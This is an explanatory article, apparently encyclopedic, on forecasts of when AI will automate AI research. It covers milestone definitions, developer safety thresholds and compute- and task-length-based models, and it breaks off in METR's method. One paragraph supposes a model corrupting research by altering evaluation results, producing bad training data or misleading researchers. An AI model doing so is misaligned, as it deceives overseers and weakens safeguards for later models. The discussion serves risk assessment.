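# Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

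## What these forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI research automation estimate when AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), consists of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. At Anthropic, a leading AI developer, AI already writes much of the code while people direct the research. Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all of this work.

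A few organisations supply most of the evidence and forecast dates. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini; all three publish figures on how their own staff use AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do, mainly by the length of the tasks they complete. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI developers, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the growth of computing power and combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*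 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

### The work and what it needs

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in a different order. The researcher writes the code for the new order, trains a small model with it, watches the run for crashes, and compares the model with one trained on the old order. Most such ideas fail. Some work on a small model but fail on a large one, so somebody has to judge whether a good result justifies a more expensive test. Forecasters call this judgement "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The work also involves a lot of engineering, such as keeping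 thousands of chips working together and finding out why a run stopped.

Progress needs labor, computing power ("compute") and data. Data means the text and code from which a model learns, and increasingly also practice tasks that a program can mark automatically. Compute serves two purposes, since developers spend it both on experiments and on the large training runs that produce the models they sell. Labor turns experiments into better methods. A method that reaches the same performance with half the training compute counts as a "compute multiplier" of two, and the combined result is effective compute:

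effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses this relation to show how much faster people must work before progress as a whole speeds up. Suppose that more compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for a range of two to three times. The next step concerns the discovery of methods, which takes both labor and compute for experiments. Her simple model gives them equal weight:

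rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same chips, four times the labor yields only twice the discoveries, and nine times the labor yields three times. Doubling the pace of progress would take a labor speed-up of roughly four to nine times. Cotra says easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast, which raises her guess of the speed-up needed at Anthropic in late 2026 to about ten times. She calls this figure very uncertain, and it assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally. But under most assumptions, an AI that doubles a researcher's output makes AI progress much less than twice as fast.

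### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer. It can open and change files, run the program, read the error message and try again until the tests pass or it stops. A person sets the task and reviews the outcome. When a chatbot suggests code, by contrast, the person has to copy it, run it and report the error.

Developers have good reason to use agents on their own work first. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Agents are also well suited to software, because running a program quickly shows whether it works. A developer's staff can also use a new model months before any customer does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported in November 2026 that the models behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased.

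Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated that the extra code more than doubles a researcher's total output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues dispute this conclusion.

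If coding takes half of a researcher's week and an agent makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do only twice as much work, because everything else takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law: the steps that have not been sped up limit the overall speed. The Decoder reported that human review of code has become such a step at Anthropic. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding therefore differ from forecasts of when it will automate research, and they usually give earlier dates.

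### Why the date matters

Better AI can speed up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project described this loop in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Forecasters call the process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. In June 2026, Anthropic said that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

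If the loop is strong, progress compounds. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives about a year after coding is automated. The forecasters worry that safety work will not speed up to match. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, takes time, and so do testing, legislation and training inspectors. A safety method that needs two years of development may arrive too late if AI makes two years' progress in one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that the pace of AI progress determines how quickly the risks grow (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research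 can keep up.

In November 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in his newsletter, thezvi, equally against plans that would take too long if the decisive events came in 2027 and plans that would collapse if they came later.

The strength of the loop is still disputed. The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Outsiders cannot properly check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

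In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the sceptic Naam cites internal figures showing that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own upward adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam's short tasks and METR's doubled pace are compatible, since a person who hands many small tasks a day to AI may gain a great deal. But they point to different futures, because the speed of a loop that needs a person every quarter of an hour is limited by that person.

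Even if AI research were completely automated, the size of the effect would still be uncertain. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to assume that AI matched top human researchers on various AI R&D tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the probability of a more than threefold acceleration. A forecaster can accept that assumption and still expect a modest effect, for instance because experiments must wait for chips or because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

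### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The following invented numbers illustrate a forecast, made at the end of 2026, of when AI will be able to do all of AI R&D.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 13% | 31% |
| 2029 | 11% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
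| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 18% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, although this forecaster sees an 82% chance that the event will not happen that year. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. It is later than the mode because the distribution has a long right tail. The event cannot happen before the present, but obstacles could delay it for decades. The spread of the distribution is as much a part of the forecast as the median. Forecasters often describe it with the 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of the event. Here those dates are mid-2027 and the end of 2045.

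Many readers of *AI 2027* missed this distinction and took the year in the title for the team's median forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. Lifland explained on AXRP that the scenario's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

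Many published dates come from mathematical models, and the people who built them may not believe the results without adjustment. The AI Futures Project therefore reports both the model's output and an all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's own view after allowing for what the model leaves out. For example, the group's original model calculated the date of full coding automation from the length of task that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which task length corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite length does.

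Several of the most prominent forecasts assume that no company or government deliberately slows development down. They describe how fast the technology could advance, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect a later date. A slowdown is a real possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

Finally, a forecast should be given with the month it was made. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected smaller speed-ups along the way. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland said that METR's findings at Anthropic had helped move his median for a "superhuman AI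 researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. The term means an AI that a developer would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), his co-authors all also expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Even without any slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028.

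## How the milestones are defined

The AI Futures Project's latest date of 2027 is for a superhuman AI researcher. Its April 2026 update gave dates for an "automated coder", and *AI 2027* focused on a "superhuman coder". Anyone who compares these dates as if they were for the same milestone will misjudge how far the group's views have moved.

### The AI Futures milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that, working by itself, is as productive as a company's coding staff would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. For a company with 100 coders, that is the raw labor of 90,000 coders as good as its best. An AI that wrote software as well as anyone at the company but cost too much to run at that scale would not qualify.

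In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described the automated coder (AC) as an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. In its model's more precise definition, a leading developer as it is today loses all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI is an AC if the company then advances as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. In April 2026, the project restated the definition, saying that a company has an AC once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

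The test compares a company with human coders and no AI to a company with AI and no human coders. It leaves out a company with both, which would usually be the fastest. An AC may therefore make mistakes that a human engineer would catch, and a developer that has one may still have good reason to employ engineers. The group's shorthand for the milestone, "full automation of coding", sounds stronger than what the test requires.

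No developer will fire its engineers to test whether its agents qualify as an AC. The closest thing to such a test is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The agents already qualify if that 40% is everyone on the team whose job is to write software, but if everyone on the team writes some code, the answer shows only that the agents are very valuable.

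In December 2025, the group replaced SC with AC as its headline coding milestone and noted that AC has a weaker efficiency requirement. The change makes sense because a company could stop needing human coders long before it could run the equivalent of 900 coders for each one it used to employ. An AC date should therefore fall earlier than an SC date from the same forecaster. When the group compared its new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, it used SC for both.

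The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), adds research taste to coding. A SAR must choose and interpret experiments as well as a developer's whole research staff would if each member were as skilled as the best. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also qualify as an AC within the 5% allowed for coding. Coding gets the larger share because developers now devote more human labor to coding than to selecting experiments. An earlier definition of SAR, like that of SC, required it to match a staff 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, but the group dropped that requirement too.

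In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues also defined SAR as a staffing choice, between the AI and a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a slightly higher standard than the December definition, which compared the AI with the best researcher at the company. Neither definition requires the AI to invent anything that no human could have thought of.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be much better than the best human. The AI Futures Project measures how much better in standard deviations (*s*), the usual unit for how far someone stands from the middle of a group:

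*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top researcher) = 2 × [*s*(top researcher) − *s*(median researcher)]

The median researcher is at zero, so a SIAR must be three times as far above the median as the top researcher is. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, better than all but about one in 740 colleagues, a SIAR is nine above. On a normal curve, only about one person in ten billion billion would reach that level. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the definition uses hypothetical researchers drawn from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. The model can use the resulting number, but nobody could check it on a real system.

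Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, not just AI research. In the model, an AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States when placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It does not have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough, so a TED-AI date from this model deserves less trust than an AC date. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the last milestone, applies SIAR's "twice the gap" idea to virtually all cognitive tasks, with the median professional in place of the median researcher.

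### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers, by contrast, define their thresholds to specify which safeguards they should have ready when a model reaches a given capability, so each threshold has to come early enough for those safeguards to be useful.

Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The company said in August 2026 that it had not reached this point. But Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's later findings as showing that it had.

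"Two years of progress" has to be measured against a reference period, and METR used March 2024 to October 2025. A slower reference period would make today's pace look like a larger speed-up. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up includes all causes, but Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7. Counting only AI's contribution puts Anthropic further from the milestone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each category of dangerous capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical. The company has tracked "AI self-improvement" as one of three categories since April 2025.

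In that month's framework document, a model reached High if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical meant fully automated AI R&D. The sign of this could be either an AI agent that surpassed human research scientists or a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company could have passed High years before its progress became five times as fast.

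In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the company placed a released model at High for AI Self-Improvement for the first time. None of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*. The new card covers two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz quotes it in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: "GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement capabilities". Sol does not, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same split. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier.

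OpenAI used five tests. The model had to:

- find out why real OpenAI research experiments had failed, from their code and logs;
- write a small program that performed a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute;
- build a model from machine-learning competition data and make accurate predictions on examples held back from it.

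All five tests cover engineering tasks with a clear measure of success. An assistant that did such work well would be very useful, but the tests do not measure how much faster a researcher would get results with it. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a good picture on their own, but sufficient when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally. The classification is therefore good evidence that the model is strong at research engineering and weak evidence about the pace of progress.

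Part of the risk OpenAI has in mind is that a model could corrupt research by altering evaluation results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. If the damage went undetected, it could weaken the safety measures used for later models. A model with enough responsibility in the work could cause this damage even if it could not replace researchers, which is a good reason to set the threshold well below an SAR.

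The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separated acceleration from automation. A model reached the acceleration level for machine-learning R&D if the company had used it to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. A model that could automate the work of every such team but one would therefore not qualify. The cost condition, like the compute budgets in the AI Futures definitions, excludes AI that could do the work but would be too expensive to replace researchers.

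### Proposed indicators

A threshold shows only whether a milestone has been reached, often after the event. Some researchers have proposed measuring automation continuously. Epoch AI's framework divides AI R&D into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Epoch further divides the work into more than 60 tasks, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (*OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*). OpenAI sorted its own coding agents' activity by these phases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that agents rarely did high-level planning.

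Anthropic rates its work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Its headline figure is the share of work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company wants other laboratories to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

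The share of tasks that AI has automated also depends heavily on how one counts the tasks. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. A company that listed monitoring as ten tasks would look more automated than a company that listed it as one. Weighting tasks by human hours helps, but the weights change as AI takes over the easier work.

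Kokotajlo would prefer to track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he wrote that if a high-quality study measured uplift every six months, forecasters would have a better trend to extrapolate than task length. They could then estimate when every engineer would be ten times as productive. They would still have to guess how good AI's research taste would be by then, but he was more comfortable with that guess than with picking a particular task length.

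OpenAI groups its indicators into research inputs, the research process, and the resulting gains in model capability, and argues that the law should require AI laboratories to report on them. Reporting all three would be valuable because they can differ widely. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, a figure based on informal polls and interviews. The company's capability scores rose only about twice as fast as before.

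### A worked example

Some of these definitions describe a capability, whatever its effect on the company. Others are based on the share of tasks that AI performs, the size of a speed-up, or which staff a company would choose to keep.

The table applies the definitions to a hypothetical AI system that writes 90% of its developer's merged code and makes the developer's overall progress 1.5 times as fast. People still have to choose the experiments. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table uses the 2025 wording.

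| Milestone | What it tests | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of merged code | Share of tasks | Yes |
| SC | Capability | No |
| AC | Staffing choice | Cannot tell |
| SAR | Staffing choice | No, people choose the experiments |
| SIAR | Capability | No |
| TED-AI | Capability | No |
| Anthropic's two years in one | Speed-up | No, 1.5 is below 2 |
| OpenAI High | Staffing equivalent | Probably |
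| OpenAI Critical | Capability or speed-up | No |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Speed-up | Depends on "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind automation | Staffing choice | No |

The system falls far short of SC because people still write a tenth of the code. By Amdahl's law, this limits total output to ten times what those people could produce alone, while SC requires about 900 times the labor of the original staff.

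The 90% figure is not enough to determine whether the system is an AC. Suppose the company's pace is 1 without AI and 1.5 with both AI and coders, and that the whole gain comes from AI coding. The system is an AC if the company could lose all its coders and still advance at a pace of at least 1, which means losing no more than a third of its present speed. This is plausible if the remaining tenth of the code is routine work that engineers happen to do themselves. It is much less plausible if the AI cannot write that tenth and the rest of the code depends on it. Two companies could therefore report the same share of AI-written code and the same speed-up even if only one of them had an AC.

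Cotra's simple model gives a rough check on whether a system that raises overall progress 1.5 times reaches OpenAI's High level. In the model, that increase requires methods to improve twice as fast, which takes about four times the labor. The High level's one extra engineer per researcher would add much less labor than that, so the system probably reaches it, even though it fails Anthropic's test.

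An AI could meet the model's version of TED-AI without meeting the plain wording. For example, an AI that could not choose AI experiments would fall short of the plain wording, because top experts would beat it at that cognitive task. But AI researchers hold a tiny fraction of American remote jobs, so the same AI could in principle still automate 95% of those jobs, which is enough for the model's version.

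### Different years, same expectations

Two forecasters can expect the same future but give different dates for the automation of AI research because they have different milestones in mind. For example, both might think that a leading developer will be able to do without its coders (AC) in 2028 and that AI will choose experiments as well as the best researchers (SAR) in 2031. If a journalist asks them when AI will automate AI research, one might answer 2028, meaning AC, and the other 2031, meaning SAR. The journalist could then report a three-year disagreement, even though the two forecasters agree on when both milestones will be reached.

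In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording and from what respondents took it to imply.

Even when forecasters agree on a milestone, they can differ over what would show that AI has reached it. Kokotajlo estimates the date of AC from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 he cut the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as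 he then estimated, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Two forecasters can also both predict AC in 2028 when one expects slow progress towards a lower requirement and the other expects fast progress towards a higher one.

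## Forecasts from the computing power required

Before anyone measured AI by the length of the tasks it could complete, forecasters estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, then looked for the year in which a developer could afford that much. The dates this method produced are now of historical interest, but newer models still use much of its mathematics.

### From the brain's speed to its training

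The first of these forecasts started from the number of operations a human brain performs each second. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The AI Futures Project credits these three with pioneering the method.

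Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses an estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which costs about $30,000, performs roughly as many. By that comparison, developers already have more than enough hardware to run a program that thinks as well as a person. They don't yet have such a program, and training one takes far more computation than running it.

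Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated training compute in *Bio Anchors* (short for "biological anchors"), her 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She reasoned that some amount of computation can produce a general intelligence, because the brain is one. She then tried to estimate how much computation had gone into "training" the brain. That amount can be defined in more than one way, and Epoch AI explains that she used six hypotheses, or anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor counts all the computation over the course of evolution since the first neurons.

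Cotra combined the anchors into a probability distribution, with a 10% chance that training would take more compute than evolution did. *GATE* later took a central estimate of about 3 × 10³⁶ operations from her report, within a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 million.

To turn the requirement into a date, she projected cheaper computation, better algorithms and larger budgets. Scott Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that compute and algorithms had both improved at steady rates for years, which made these projections much easier than estimating the requirement. Her median was 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

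### Adding AI's own contribution

Cotra's projection left out the help that AI might give to AI research along the way. Tom Davidson included it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He divided all cognitive work into tasks, weighted them by their economic value in 2020, and assumed that an AI trained with more effective compute could do more of them. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI to perform 20% of the tasks would take 10³² operations, and training one to perform all of them would take 10³⁶, or 10,000 times as many.

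As training runs cross this gap, AI takes over more of the research that improves the next runs. If AI does half the research tasks, Amdahl's law limits the gain in output to a factor of two. Davidson assumed that abundant work on the automated tasks could partly make up for scarce human work on the rest, which raises the limit to eight. In general, when AI does a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. The exponent of 3 comes from his guess about how well one task can substitute for another. His model also counts computing power for experiments as an input to software research.

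With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap took about 12 years without help from AI and about five years with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research.

*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, also has a gap, but automation affects research less directly. AI takes over tasks throughout the economy, which raises output and, in turn, spending on chips and research. With the default settings, AI can do 10% of all tasks until effective compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all of them at 3 × 10³⁶.

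### The growth law for software

Both models need a rule for how much better software becomes when developers put more effort into research. They borrow one from the economics of growth, where each improvement can make the next one harder to find. In *GATE*, the rule for software efficiency is:

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

- *S* is software efficiency: how many operations with the methods of early 2025 one operation is now worth. It starts at 1.
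- (d*S*/d*t*) / *S* is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency.
- *I* is spending on software research, in dollars per year.
- *λ* (lambda) determines how much extra spending helps at any one time. When it is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the growth rate, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *φ* (phi) determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.
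- *θ* (theta) is a constant that makes the formula match the growth rate at the start.

The default values are *λ* = 0.14, *φ* = 0.32 and *θ* = 0.0307, and initial spending is $5 billion a year. The example below treats each year as a single step, but the model updates continuously.

In the first year *S* is 1, so *S*^(−*φ*) is also 1. The spending term is 5,000,000,000^0.14, or about 22.8. The growth rate is 0.0307 × 1 × 22.8 = 0.70, so software efficiency rises by 70%, from 1 to 1.70.

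In the second year spending stays the same, but the growth rate falls to 0.0307 × 0.84 × 22.8 = 0.59, or 59%, because 1.70^(−0.32) is about 0.84. Software efficiency rises from 1.70 to about 2.70. Doubling the second-year budget would lift growth only to about 65%. To keep it at 70%, developers would have to spend about $17 billion, more than three times as much as in the first year.

The evidence for these exponents is limited. For *λ*, *GATE* starts with an estimate of 0.4 for human research labor on Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. It then multiplies this by 0.35 because extra money translates only weakly into extra research labor.

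The labor figure of 0.4 becomes important if AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency would then let a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 2^(0.4 − 0.32), or about 1.06, so progress would gradually accelerate. If *φ* were 0.5, each doubling would instead slow growth by about 7%. *GATE* allows values of *φ* from 0.1 to 1, which covers both outcomes. This simple calculation ignores any shortage of compute for experiments.

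### The dates and how they moved

Davidson compared his model's best-guess dates with Cotra's for three possible training requirements.

| Operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is a more demanding threshold. The two methods' forecasts therefore differ by more than the table shows. Davidson attributed most of the difference to help from AI before full automation, and some to faster growth in spending on training.

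Davidson's simulations put the median at 2043, although the AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the model's original date. In December 2025 the group reported that the same model, with newer data, gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms had both improved faster than expected. It also reported a date of 2034 using *GATE*'s median settings. Neither model's dates are specifically for automating AI research, which Davidson expected to be somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole.

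Davidson's cautious assumption about software accounts for part of the shift. Most measurements he had seen suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train human-level AI. At that rate, efficiency grows 16-fold in a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years.

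Changing the estimated training requirement had a similar effect. When Davidson lowered the median estimate from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033, without any new evidence about the pace of progress. Someone who accepted every trend in the model could therefore still disagree with its date by a decade.

### How much the anchors are worth

The obvious weakness of these forecasts is their choice of anchor. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Training Google's Gemini Ultra took about 50 times as many, and the model still could not do everything an adult can. A forecast that uses a human lifetime as its anchor must therefore correct for how much less efficiently computers learn than people do.

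Cotra put this correction at a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objected that she had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine learning of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later, despite very different algorithms. The objection is serious because the correction was supposed to describe the algorithms of one particular year.

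Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is also largely a guess. He thought that anything from a tenfold to a 100-million-fold gap was plausible, and his evidence pointed in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might need two more improvements of that size, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
- Studies of people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", in his word, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. This suggests a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold.
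- Some tasks may require training in which the model thinks for a month about each example, while others need only ten seconds. If AI needs the longer kind only for the hardest tasks, the gap exceeds 100,000-fold.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap unexpectedly brings the date forward, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of compute. *GATE*, too, describes the evidence for its gap as weak. Both models also leave out the supply of training data, and a shortage could delay progress even if compute kept growing.

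Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method, but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes) that it was useful for setting limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence of the wide range, but a much weaker one of the 2050 median, which depends on how much weight each anchor receives.

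Defenders can also point to the method's record, which the AI Futures Project calls surprisingly good. The group thinks Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did well compared with what most of their contemporaries would probably have predicted, but this is an impression, since it did not score the contemporaries' forecasts. Moravec's first date has passed without human-level AI, and Kurzweil's and Legg's are still to come. But a forecast made around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s looks far more reasonable now than it did then.

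According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), events have confirmed most of Cotra's disputed assumptions, including that AI would keep improving with scale, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The dates under discussion in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Kurzweil and Legg used a cruder comparison with the brain and arrived at dates that now look more accurate than hers. The method's success so far therefore seems to come much more from accounting for the growth of computing power than from measuring the brain correctly.

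By December 2025, the AI Futures Project was using the trend in time horizons, instead of comparisons with the brain, to estimate the effective compute needed. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to the remaining progress than larger training runs do.

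## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

Researchers can measure how long a task an AI can complete, whereas they can't observe how much computation trained the human brain. METR has measured task length for models from GPT-2 (2019) onwards, and forecasters extend its trend until it reaches tasks long enough to count as a job. The measure also fits a common view that AI mainly lacks the ability to do long tasks. Lifland told AXRP that when work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train it for those.

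### How METR measures a time horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper by Thomas Kwa, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others. It has six steps:

1. METR collects software and research-engineering tasks that a program can score. The first set had 170 tasks, and the January 2026 version had 228.
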